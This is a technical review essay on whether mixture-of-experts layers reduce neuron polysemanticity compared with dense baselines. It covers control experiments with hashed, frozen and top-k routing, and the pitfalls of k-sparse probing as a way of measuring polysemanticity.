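Widening a layer normally adds weights as well as neurons. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to add only neurons. Its simplest task has 32 true-or-false inputs, divided into eight clauses of four. The right answer is "yes" if all four inputs of at least one clause are true, so each clause is a feature. The network has one hidden layer of eight ReLU neurons, each of which reads all 32 inputs, so there are 256 input weights.

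After training this network, Kong and colleagues split each neuron into two sub-neurons. Each sub-neuron keeps the old weights for half of the inputs and has no connection to the other half, so the 16 sub-neurons still have 256 input weights in total. They divide the inputs either at random or so that each clause stays together. Splitting also duplicates the output weights, so they delete the smallest weights in the network to compensate. They then train the split network and the original for the same amount of time.

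| | Dense | Random split | Split by clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.7% | 88.7% | 99.4% |
| Total capacity of the eight clauses | 3.94 | 6.85 | 6.98 |
| Average cosine similarity between neurons | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The accuracies come from a long illustrative run, and the other figures are averages over five shorter ones. Capacity rose from about half a dimension per clause to nearly seven eighths. The fall in cosine similarity, which measures how alike the neurons' weight vectors are, is weaker evidence because two halves of one neuron receive different inputs, making their similarity zero by construction, and because the dense figure varied a lot between runs (±0.23). Neither measure fully explains the accuracies, since random splits and splits by clause have almost the same capacity but differ by 11 points in accuracy.

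Eight neurons are enough to solve the task perfectly without sharing features, although Kong and colleagues describe the dense network as limited by neurons that share them. Kong and colleagues encode a true input as a number between 3 and 3.5 and a false one as a number between 0 and 0.5. Each clause can have its own neuron, with a weight of 1 on each of its four inputs and a bias of −11. Four true inputs add up to at least 12, while three true inputs and one false one add up to at most 11, so the neuron activates only when its clause is true. Training failed to find this solution with eight neurons and came close with 16, which suggests that extra neurons can make a clean solution easier to reach even when fewer would be enough.

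In their theoretical argument, they count collisions, cases in which one neuron reads every input of two clauses and could therefore respond to both. In the dense network, all eight neurons read every input, and eight clauses form 28 pairs, so there are 224 collisions. A sub-neuron with a random half of the inputs reads all eight inputs of a given pair with a probability of roughly 1/256, so 16 sub-neurons and 28 pairs give fewer than two expected collisions. In general, cutting each neuron into α parts multiplies the expected number of collisions by about 1/α^(2k−1), or 1/128 here, where k is now the number of inputs per clause.

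Random splits can also separate a clause's four inputs, and a neuron can compute the clause only if it reads all of them. Kong and colleagues estimate that keeping the chance of missing any clause below 10% would take about 35 starting neurons, and this network had eight. With eight, the chance that no sub-neuron reads all the inputs of a given clause is more than 40%. This may be why random splits did so much worse than splits by clause.

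### Are the extra neurons responsible?

Kong and colleagues attribute the gains to giving sub-neurons separate inputs, not to the added neurons alone. As evidence, they use a control that has the same number of sub-neurons and weights but gives each sub-neuron a random set of inputs, so sub-neurons split from the same neuron can share inputs and some inputs are left out. They tested it on sorting images into 100 classes, using inputs from CLIP, a pretrained vision model. Accuracies are in percent.

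| Starting neurons | Dense | Overlapping inputs | Separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| 64 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 |

The results support the caution only in part. With four starting neurons, the overlapping version gained as much as the separate version, and with eight it gained seven of the eight points. It fell below the dense network only at 32 neurons and above, where the separate version stayed slightly ahead. The collision estimate can't explain that difference because it allows inputs to overlap and so predicts about the same benefit for both versions.

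The gains also shrink quickly as the network widens, from 18 points at four neurons to 0.2 at 128. They shrink more slowly when there are more features to represent. With ten starting neurons, random splits added 0.8 points on a 40-class version of the task and 5.9 points on the 100-class version. The ratio of features to neurons therefore seems to matter more than the number of neurons, so a capacity effect measured on a simple data set may not hold on a rich one.

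These experiments show that neuron count, parameter count and connection pattern are three separate variables. Widening a dense layer adds neurons and parameters but keeps the connection pattern. Splitting neurons increases their number and changes the connection pattern but keeps the parameter count. An MoE layer has more neurons and parameters than its active-matched baseline, but each neuron still reads the whole residual stream, as in a dense layer. A researcher who added the missing neurons to a dense baseline by thinning out its connections would match the MoE's neuron and parameter counts but not its connection pattern. The wide dense baseline proposed for OLMoE matches the MoE on all three.

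### Limits in toy models

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) varied the number of neurons directly. Their data had 512 features, about eight of which were present at a time. A fixed random matrix mixed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer had to recover the original features. To score a neuron, they presented each feature alone and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of all its responses. A neuron that responds with 1 to one feature, 0.25 to another and 0 to the rest scores 0.8. They generally called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

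Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons, and with modestly more neurons than features, every feature could have at least one. But the percentage of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at 512 neurons, one per feature. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would raise the percentage in the widest layers. Past 512 neurons, extra width would look like a benefit if a study counted monosemantic neurons and a loss if it reported their percentage.

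Part of the reason is that even the cleanest networks kept a group of polysemantic neurons, which responded to most features and adjusted the network's overall confidence. The group had about as many neurons as the mixture had numbers: 33 for 32, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128. If something similar happens in transformers, the number of such neurons would depend on the width of the residual stream, which is another reason to keep that width equal across models.

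Extra neurons also stop helping when too many features are active at once. With about 128 features active in a mixture of 64 numbers, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

Networks with 1,024 neurons that differed only in learning rate reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, while at low rates many neurons responded to a large share of the features. Starting the biases at −1 instead of near zero gave highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate. A comparison of two widths at a single learning rate could therefore mostly reflect which width that rate suits. Training each width at several rates and reporting the range would guard against this.

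Jermyn and colleagues also tried to reduce the compute that wide layers need by wiring them sparsely at random, and the loss rose considerably. Kong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but the set-ups differ. In the mixture, every feature is spread over all 64 numbers, so a missing connection loses information about all the features, whereas a clause depends on only four inputs. That can't be the whole explanation, because splitting also worked on CLIP inputs, where features are probably spread out too. It may also matter that Kong and colleagues split neurons that had already learned something.

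### Polysemanticity by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are plenty of them, which the paper calls incidental polysemanticity. Before training, each feature is by chance slightly better aligned with one neuron than with the others. Under some kinds of regularization or noise, training increases this difference until only that neuron represents the feature. If two unrelated features start out best aligned with the same neuron, it may end up representing both.

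With m neurons, two features land on the same one with probability 1/m. Since n features form about n²/2 pairs, about n²/(2m) pairs should share a neuron. Roughly half of these overlaps should last. If the two features push the neuron in opposite directions, a ReLU readout can separate them, as with the directions 1 and −1 earlier. If they push it the same way, they interfere and one moves elsewhere. For 256 features, that leaves about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and about four in a layer of 4,096. Getting below one would take more than 16,000 neurons.

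This calculation assumes that no two features occur together. Features that do occur together would interfere if they shared a neuron, so fewer would probably end up sharing one by accident in realistic data. Even so, Lecomte and colleagues give a reason to expect extra width to keep reducing polysemanticity well after there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Polysemantic neurons in a large dense baseline therefore don't prove that it lacks capacity. Since regularization can cause polysemanticity, a dense model and an MoE with different regularization are poorly matched even if they are the same size.

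### Width in trained transformers

The best direct evidence from language models comes from a small study, *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026). It trained five-layer transformers on simple children's stories, with a residual width of 256 and between 256 and 16,384 neurons per layer, and scored 100 neurons from each of several models. For each neuron, a language model describes the inputs that activate it most, then uses only this description to guess which of 20 new examples activate it. The score is the share of correct guesses, and random guessing gives 0.5.

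Dense models with 256, 1,024 and 8,192 neurons per layer scored 0.565, 0.605 and 0.667. The last two have four and 32 neurons per residual dimension, the same ratios as OLMo-1B and OLMoE. The score rose by only 0.06 between them, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.55 to 0.65 and 0.61 to 0.72). Scoring 400 neurons per model would halve the width of the intervals, but the variation between training runs would still be unknown because all the models share one random seed. The direction of the change at least agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that wider layers are more interpretable in small chess models.

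Korznikov and colleagues also trained a model with 8,192 neurons per layer that keeps only the eight strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. It scored 0.866 and had the same loss as the dense model with 1,024 neurons. Their scores differ by 0.26. Width accounts for 0.06 of this difference and sparse activation for 0.20. The subtraction is the same as in the two-baseline design for MoEs, but the sparse model is not an MoE. It computes all 8,192 neurons before discarding most of them, and it selects neurons individually by activation instead of switching them on in blocks. The comparison still shows that sparse activation can have a large effect when width has a small one.

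They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers of 8,192. Its neurons were heavily polysemantic, each typically drawing on about 150 sparse ones. One responded to body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". This fits the idea that a shortage of neurons forces features to share them. However, the dense layer also lacked the sparse layer's limit of eight active neurons, and without an 8,192-neuron dense imitation there is no way to tell how much of the mixing came from the smaller width.

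Wide dense layers may develop something like routing on their own. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies ordinary feed-forward networks on data that fall into clusters, each with its own rule for the right answer. The networks had no router or cluster labels, but during training a substantial fraction of the neurons came to specialize in a single cluster, and many of these activated mainly on inputs from that cluster. If dense language models do the same with different kinds of text, a large dense baseline already has some of the specialization that people expect from an MoE, and the routing effect is only what an explicit router adds.

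## Controls that change routing and leave both parameter counts alone

Compared with a wide dense baseline, an MoE switches most neurons off on each token, does so in blocks, and uses a trained router to choose which blocks process which tokens. Any of these changes could make neurons less polysemantic, and the comparison measures only their combined effect. Researchers can separate them by training additional models that each store as many neurons as the MoE but differ from it in one respect.

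| Control | Stays fixed | Changes | Scored for polysemanticity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed or frozen router | Stored and active neurons, expert size | How tokens reach experts | No |
| More, smaller experts | Stored and active neurons | Size of the blocks | Only in toy models |
| More or fewer active experts | Stored neurons, expert size | Number of active neurons | No |
| Top-k dense layer | Stored and active neurons | Neurons switch on singly, not in blocks | Yes, but not beside a matched MoE |
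| All experts on | Stored neurons, expert size | No neuron is switched off | No |

Two of these controls, the ones that vary the number of active experts, change the active count on purpose.

### Fixing which tokens go to which expert

A hashed MoE replaces the router with a lookup table. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021), Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues filled in the table before training, so that every occurrence of a token goes to the same expert whatever its context. Assigning tokens at random overloads some experts, because a few tokens are very common. They also built a balanced table by assigning tokens from most to least frequent, each to the emptiest expert so far. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) uses a simpler rule that numbers the tokens roughly by frequency, divides each number by the number of experts and uses the remainder to pick the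 expert. The balanced table and the remainder rule both balance less well with hundreds of experts, since one common token can exceed an expert's fair share of the load.

A frozen router is a router whose weights stay at their random starting values. It still routes each token by its vector, so tokens with similar vectors tend to reach the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that this similarity is enough to explain which tokens share experts, and that specialization therefore comes from the model's representations and not from the router's design. The rest of the model can also adapt to a frozen router by learning vectors that the router separates well. The assignment of tokens to experts can therefore still change during training, whereas hashing keeps it fixed.

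If extra neurons explain the MoE's advantage, the learned, frozen and hashed versions should all be about equally polysemantic. If the advantage comes from learning to keep unrelated features apart, the hashed version should lose most of it, and the frozen version may lose little. If any stable division of tokens among experts is enough, the hashed version should do as well as the learned one.

Hashing by token identity can make neurons look less polysemantic than they are. Each expert only processes a fixed list of tokens, so a neuron that responds to "cat" and "tax" in a dense model would appear to respond only to "cat" in an expert that never receives "tax", even with the same weights. This doesn't happen for features that depend on context, such as being inside a LaTeX formula, because the hash spreads them over all the experts. A study with a hashed model should therefore report token-specific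 and context-dependent features separately.

Roller and colleagues also tried two tables that would make a sharper test. One sends tokens with similar embeddings to the same expert, and the other spreads each group of similar tokens across all the experts. Neither version has a learned router, and both have the same neurons, so if the experts' loads are also equal, a difference in polysemanticity would have to come from which tokens share an expert. If separating unrelated features matters, grouping similar tokens should give cleaner neurons. It gave slightly worse predictions: a perplexity of 23.90, against 23.17 for spreading them out. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.)

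### What fixed routing does to loss

Two studies trained MoEs with fixed routers alongside both dense baselines. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) used four experts per layer, each as large as the feed-forward layer of a small GPT-2 model. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) used 1,024 experts of one neuron each. The table gives their perplexities, which are not comparable between columns because the data differ.

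| | Fan and colleagues | Ternovtsii and Bilak |
|---|---|---|
| Active experts | 2 of 4 | 12 of 1,024 |
| Active-matched dense | 10.831 | 34.49 |
| Total-matched dense | 10.071 | 29.36 |
| Learned router | 9.907 | 33.93 |
| Frozen random router | 9.810 | 35.03 |
| Hash by position in the text | not run | 36.04 |
| Router redrawn at every step | 11.752 | not run |

Fan and colleagues found that a frozen router worked as well as a learned one. Keeping the assignment of inputs to experts stable mattered much more than learning it. When they redrew the router's weights at every training step, perplexity rose to 11.752, close to the 11.815 of a dense model with a feed-forward layer the size of one expert. Experts that receive a random mix of inputs probably all learn much the same thing, so four of them perform little better than one.

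In Ternovtsii and Bilak's experiments, the frozen and hashed models did worse than a dense model with 12 neurons per layer, despite storing 85 times as many. This may be partly because the hashed models routed tokens by position, which carries little information about content. Roller and colleagues found that hashing by position was slightly worse than having no experts (25.07 against 24.90), while hashing by token identity (23.16) was better than a learned router (23.65). Position hashing avoids the lexical side effect, but the resulting model may be too weak for a fair comparison of neurons. The frozen and hashed results in the table also come from single runs. They mainly show that such models train, and that their loss can be above or below the active-matched baseline's.

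None of these studies scored the neurons of a hashed or frozen model. The nearest evidence comes from comparing learned routers with different starting points. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 toy MoEs of ten experts from an ordinary random start, and another 100 whose routers initially assigned each expert its own set of features. In the second group, 335 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly, compared with 461 in the first. By the researchers' counts, the second group also had more cleanly represented features, 1,014 compared with 706. Both groups had the same capacity, so the assignment of features to experts can matter by itself, at least for superposition in toy models.

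The effect was smaller in a real network. In a chess model with two of eight experts active, Yang and colleagues replaced a standard router with one that favors experts with sparse activations. With ReLU experts, both scores for how well the model's internal features match the board state rose slightly, one from 0.418 to 0.428 and the other from 0.829 to 0.840. With GELU experts, one score rose by 0.006 and the other fell by 0.020. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that two kinds of learned router produce experts of similar semantic coherence, and attributes the experts' specialization to the training recipe. These results suggest that the kind of learned router matters little, but they leave open whether it matters that the router is learned.

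Ternovtsii and Bilak could probably fill part of the gap without training another model. In a companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), they inspected the ten words that each of 8,192 single-neuron experts promotes most. They judged about 15% of the experts clearly monosemantic and 65% moderately polysemantic. They also call such experts "monosemantic by construction", but their own count contradicts this. A single neuron has only one input direction and one output direction, but several features can share a direction. They did not inspect the hashed model, the frozen one or the dense baselines in the same way, so nobody knows whether 15% is high.

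### More, smaller experts

A layer with eight experts of 2,048 neurons, two of them active, stores 16,384 neurons and uses 4,096. A layer with 64 experts of 256 neurons, 16 of them active, stores and uses the same numbers. The second layer has smaller experts and about 490 trillion possible sets of active experts, compared with 28 in the first.

The capacity explanation predicts that the two layers will be equally polysemantic. If routing helps by keeping unrelated features apart, the layer with smaller experts should be less polysemantic, because fewer neurons have to activate together. That layer might also need fewer copies of a feature that appears in many kinds of text, since the router could combine one small expert for that feature with different experts for each kind.

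The router's share of the parameters grows as the experts shrink. It is negligible with 256 neurons per expert, but with a single SwiGLU neuron per expert the router would have a third as many parameters as the experts, so the total parameter counts would no longer match.

Chaudhari and colleagues ran this control on toy models with 20 total hidden dimensions. They compared four experts of five dimensions each (one active), ten of two (two active) and 20 of one (five active), which kept the active width at four or five dimensions. The number of features per dimension fell as the experts got smaller. Reconstruction error also fell, so worse task performance does not explain the drop in features per dimension.

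The score itself is harder to trust because the paper describes one of its terms in two incompatible ways. The score multiplies each expert's features per dimension by a weight p, adds up the results and divides by k, the number of active experts. The paper describes p both as the probability that the expert is used, which would add up to k over all experts, and as the expert's average gate, which would add up to one. If p is the average gate, dividing by k (1, 2 and 5 in the three models) would lower the score as k rises, even if every expert were equally crowded. Recomputing the score without the gates would show whether crowding itself differs between the models.

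In larger networks, the evidence is about whole experts. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) fine-tuned image models with 32 or 256 experts. With 32, one expert handled alligators, limousines and a quilt, while many of the 256 handled one class of image or one broader category. An expert that handles fewer things may still contain polysemantic neurons. These layers also differ from ordinary MoEs because they combine all their experts through shared, factorized weights.

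### More or fewer active experts

In another control, every model has eight experts of 2,048 neurons each and is trained with one, two, four or eight of them active, so stored capacity stays the same. Polysemanticity should stay flat if capacity alone matters, and rise with the number of active experts if sparse routing matters.

Such a sweep also changes how much each model computes and how many tokens each expert trains on. A trend could come from any of these, so a sweep is better for testing whether sparsity matters than for explaining why.

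Changing the number of active experts can change the loss, but doesn't always. Fan and colleagues got perplexities of 10.188, 9.907 and 9.711 with one, two and three of four experts active. Ternovtsii and Bilak got 33.93, 34.12 and 33.92 with 12, 24 and 48 of 1,024 experts active, differences no larger than the variation between seeds, but 36.14 with only one active. The first three of their models would be unusually good for testing polysemanticity, because the number of active neurons quadruples while the loss stays level. Neither study scored neurons for polysemanticity. Herbst and colleagues do report trends, but their data come from released models that differ in much besides the number of active experts.

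### A wide dense layer that keeps its strongest neurons

*Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers* (2023) treats MoEs and several other designs as ways to approximate one wide layer using only some of its neurons. If the neurons' output vectors all have the same norm, the natural choice is to keep the neurons with the largest activations. A top-k dense layer selects individual neurons this way, whereas an MoE keeps whole blocks of neurons that a router picks before the layer computes any activations.

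A top-k dense layer that keeps 4,096 of its 16,384 neurons active stores and uses as many neurons as the MoE, but doesn't group them into experts or use a router. If sparse activation alone reduces polysemanticity, this layer should match the MoE. If its neurons are less polysemantic than the MoE's, grouping neurons into experts increases polysemanticity. If the MoE is less polysemantic than an ordinary wide layer but the top-k layer is not, sparse activation alone doesn't explain the difference, and the experts or the router must be involved.

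This control matches the MoE in active neurons but uses more computation. The layer has to compute every activation to find the largest, so with SwiGLU neurons it uses all of its input weights and a quarter of its output weights, or three quarters of its parameters, compared with one quarter for the MoE. *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (2024) reports that the selection step is slow on current hardware and doesn't speed up training or inference, so this control takes about as long to train as the large dense model.

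Only this control has good measurements on language models. The sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues scored far higher on interpretability than an equally wide dense model, and *TopK Language Models* (2025) also reports that top-k selection makes neurons specialize more in single concepts. Neither result transfers directly to a comparison with an MoE. Korznikov and colleagues kept eight of 8,192 neurons, or one in 1,024, while an MoE with two of eight experts active keeps one in four. A ReLU layer may already leave three quarters of its neurons at zero, in which case a top-k rule that keeps one in four would change nothing. Reporting how many neurons are active in the ordinary wide layer would show whether the rule has any effect.

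### All experts on

An MoE trained with every expert active on every token has all the neurons of the large dense model and differs from it only in its gates. The gates should be rescaled to average one, because otherwise a softmax over eight experts shrinks each expert's output to about an eighth.

If an MoE's neurons are less polysemantic because most experts are off, this model's neurons should be about as polysemantic as the large dense model's. If they are only as polysemantic as the sparse MoE's, then weighting the experts is enough, without switching any off. However, a trained router can push most gates close to zero, which is effectively sparse routing, so the result needs to be reported with the distribution of gate values.

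The gates seem to reduce loss only slightly. With two experts, both active, Fan and colleagues got a perplexity of 10.761, compared with 10.831 for a dense layer of the same total width. Nobody appears to have compared the neurons in two such models.

According to *HyperRouter* (2023), the method in *Sparse MoE as the New Dropout* (2023) keeps the router frozen at its random initialization, increases the number of active experts from two to all of them during training, and runs the finished model with half or all of its experts. Although this method resembles a routing control, it can't show whether freezing the router or changing the number of active experts affected the neurons.

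### Changing the router after training

Shuffling a finished MoE's router, or switching on all its experts, would take much less compute than training a new model, but by then the experts have adapted to the router. A neuron in an expert that has only ever received German might respond strongly to English legal terms because training never penalized that response. Sending the expert English text would make the neuron look polysemantic, even though this response never affected the model's output in normal use.

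Ternovtsii and Bilak's results show that changing a model's routing after training can have a very different effect from training a model with different routing. One of their models routes each token three times per layer and picks four experts each time. When they made the trained model reuse its first choice all three times, perplexity rose from 34.62 to 37.26, although its choices had already been 97% the same. A model trained from the start to route only once, picking 12 experts together, reached 33.93. The first model had learned to rely on later routing steps that a model can be trained to do without.

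Changing the router after training can show whether its filtering accounts for part of a finished model's score. It does if the neurons look clean only on the tokens the router sends them. Testing whether routing leads training to produce cleaner neurons requires training a model under each kind of routing.

### Distilling a dense layer into experts

Models trained separately may represent different features. Distillation reduces this problem by training new layers to imitate an existing one. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) recorded the inputs and outputs of the middle feed-forward layer in each of three small dense language models, on about 4 million tokens of Wikipedia text. He then trained narrower dense layers, and MoEs with 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts, to reproduce the outputs. Half of each MoE's active neurons belonged to a shared expert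 that always ran.

The MoE students imitated the layer better than dense students with the same number of active neurons, and in some cases matched a dense student with eight times as many. This advantage nearly vanished when Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance replaced the recorded inputs, so it depends on structure in the model's representations.

His explanation is that each real input combines only a few directions from a large dictionary. Suppose each input is one of d perpendicular directions, and the layer only has to copy it. An MoE can do this with one active neuron, by giving each direction its own single-neuron expert and running one expert per input. A dense layer needs at least d active neurons, because its output must be able to point in all d directions. For Gaussian inputs, which mix all directions at once, he proves that an MoE with fewer than d/2 active neurons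 can't copy them well unless it has an enormous number of possible expert combinations.

This design is useful as a control for polysemanticity because every student has the same inputs and target, so large differences in what the layers compute show up as imitation error. It also takes little compute. But Boix-Adsera measured only how much of the output's variance each student reproduced, not what its neurons respond to, and he matched the students only on active neurons. Separating capacity from routing would require a dense student with as many neurons as the MoE has in total, and students that imitate the layer equally well.

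*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) decomposes dense layers into sparsely active experts and tests how well an expert's activation predicts a concept. The experts were competitive with other methods on 20 tasks about whole text samples and slightly weaker on ten about single tokens. However, this test measures experts rather than the neurons in an ordinary expert layer. Distillation of any kind also leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so it can't show how routing affects neurons when the whole model is trained with routing.

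### A worked design

The example transformer has a residual width of 512 and SwiGLU neurons with 1,536 weights each. Each MoE layer has eight experts, two of them active, with 2,048 neurons per expert. Comparing five models separates the main explanations. The parameter counts are for one feed-forward layer and exclude the router's 4,096 weights.

| Model | Neurons stored | Neurons active | Weights stored | Weights used per token |
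|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense | 4,096 | 4,096 | 6.3 million | 6.3 million |
| Large dense | 16,384 | 16,384 | 25.2 million | 25.2 million |
| Learned MoE | 16,384 | 4,096 | 25.2 million | 6.3 million |
| Hashed MoE | 16,384 | 4,096 | 25.2 million | 6.3 million |
| Top-k dense | 16,384 | 4,096 | 25.2 million | 18.9 million |

All five models have the same depth, attention layers and training text. In the hashed MoE, a balanced table assigns each token to one of the 28 possible pairs of experts. Each expert belongs to seven pairs, so it receives about a quarter of the text, as in the learned MoE. The hashed model can keep a trained score for each expert and use the scores only to weight the assigned pair. It then has the same parameters as the learned MoE and differs only in which experts process each token.

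The top-k model also controls for how much training each neuron gets. Each of its neurons is active on a quarter of the tokens on average, so its output weights train on about as many tokens as an expert neuron's. If the learned MoE's neurons are less polysemantic than the top-k model's, less training per neuron is unlikely to be the reason.

With P again standing for polysemanticity, the hashed model splits the routing effect in two:

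P(large dense) − P(learned MoE) = [P(large dense) − P(hashed MoE)] + [P(hashed MoE) − P(learned MoE)]

The first bracket is the effect of dividing tokens among experts in a fixed way, and the second is the effect of learning how to divide them. The next table gives invented scores between 0 and 1, where higher means more polysemantic, and the most likely interpretation of each pattern.

| Small dense | Large dense | Learned MoE | Hashed MoE | Top-k dense | Likeliest reading |
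|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Extra neurons explain the whole gap |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 | The learned assignment to experts matters most |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 | Any stable division among experts is enough |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.40 | Selecting neurons by content is enough, with or without experts |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | Sparse activation is enough, however it comes about |
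| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.30 | Routing makes neurons more polysemantic, and extra neurons hide it |

The third and fifth rows need a check for the lexical side effect, because hashing by token identity could produce a low score without changing how the neurons developed. If the hashed model's advantage disappears for features that depend on context, the side effect is the more likely explanation.

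The number of seeds needed depends on how much scores vary between training runs, which a pilot study has to estimate. If the standard deviation is 0.02, four runs of each model give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 between two models at the 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.03 with the same probability takes about eight runs of each model. The comparison therefore needs 20 or 40 training runs in total. Each run of the hashed model needs a new hash table, since a single table might be unusually good or bad.

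The pilot should cover every type of model, because noise differs between architectures. Among five versions of Ternovtsii and Bilak's MoE, the standard deviation of perplexity across three seeds ranged from 0.03 to 0.25. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors* found that a measure of expert coherence varied about twice as much between seeds with a linear router as with a cosine one.

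## Measuring polysemanticity on equal terms in both architectures

The subtractions in these designs work only if the score P treats expert neurons and dense neurons alike. Herbst and colleagues scored language models with k-sparse probing, which measures how well a few neurons predict a concept. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed this method on dense models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Some choices that do little harm when comparing dense models with each other can favor an MoE when comparing it with a dense model.

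### Predicting a concept from k neurons

Suppose the concept is "this token is inside a LaTeX fraction". The method has five steps.

1. Collect tokens that lie inside fractions and tokens that don't, and set some of both aside for testing.
2. Run the model and record the activation h_j of every neuron j in one dense layer or one expert.
3. On the training tokens, compute how far each neuron's mean activation differs between the two groups:

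   a_j = |mean(h_j with the concept) − mean(h_j without it)|

4. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences and fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of their activations into a probability that the concept is present. This classifier is the probe.
5. Compare the probe's yes-or-no answers on the test tokens with the labels.

The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of concept tokens that get a "yes"):

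F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 test tokens are inside fractions and the probe classifies 120 tokens as inside fractions, 90 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.82.

Researchers then vary k. If F1 is 0.95 with one neuron and 0.97 with 64, a single neuron carries nearly all the information about the concept. If F1 is 0.65 with one neuron and 0.97 with 64, the concept is spread over many neurons.

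A large gap doesn't prove that the neurons are polysemantic. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a model could represent living female soccer players with three monosemantic neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer, so a three-neuron probe would do well where a one-neuron probe would do badly. A model could also detect athletes with a separate neuron for each sport. Only one of those neurons would be active for each athlete, so checking which neurons are active together can rule out superposition.

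### Good detectors that also respond to other things

A high score at k = 1 shows that one neuron separates the concept from the other tokens in the test, but the neuron may still respond to things the test left out. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a compound term such as "prime factors" but not to "prime" or "factors" in other combinations. They tried 21 terms and found many neurons that were almost perfect. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

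Inspecting a neuron's strongest activations doesn't solve the problem. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", which didn't show what else activates it.

A neuron can have a high F1 score for a rare concept even when most of its activations have another cause. Suppose a neuron activates on every token in a paper's title and on 1% of all other tokens. Its F1 on a balanced test set is above 0.99. But if only one token in 200 belongs to a title, two thirds of its activations in ordinary text come from something else. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for titles, which accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, so the neuron was arguably monosemantic, but the F1 score was not enough to establish that.

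They also imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. A probe tested only on code would make all 100 look monosemantic. Recent studies have found similar mixing in MoE experts. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many candidate features, to find the 20 features that best predict when the router picks an expert. It then grouped all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into about 11 clusters on average in both OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared with one for an expert with a single subject and about 17 for features drawn at random. One expert handled C preprocessor directives as well as herbs and spices. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) also concludes that single experts serve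 unrelated concepts, although the sequence of experts that a token passes through is much more specific.

Such an expert could still have separate neurons for preprocessor directives and spices, or it could use the same neurons for both, since the two seldom occur together. Herbst and colleagues drew the tokens for their code concepts from GitHub and for their LaTeX concepts from scientific papers, so their probes would be unlikely to reveal a neuron that responds to both directives and spices. A better test would add tokens from everything else the expert processes.

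A neuron that responds to only one thing may still have little effect on the model's output. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) shows that the information neurons encode is not the same as the information the model uses. Setting a neuron's activation to zero and measuring the change in loss tests use more directly. When Gurnee and colleagues did this to a French neuron in a model with about 12,000 neurons, loss on French text rose by 8%. Removing one neuron from a model with 524,000 raised it by only 0.2%. Because the effect shrinks as the number of neurons grows, a comparison between an MoE and a smaller dense model should be based on which kinds of text show a rise in loss, not on the size of the rise.

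### The best of 1,024 experts

Herbst and colleagues report each concept's score at the best layer, and in MoEs they judge a layer by its best expert. OLMoE's score is therefore the best of 1,024 candidates (16 layers of 64 experts), while OLMo-7B's is the best of 32, one per layer. Gurnee and colleagues also report the best layer, but all their models are dense and have at most 32 layers.

The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. This error grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of test tokens, so it is larger for the MoE, which has more candidates and fewer test tokens for each. Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens per concept and tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. An average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of them, or 625. Herbst and colleagues held out a quarter for testing, which leaves about 156 test tokens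 per expert, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer.

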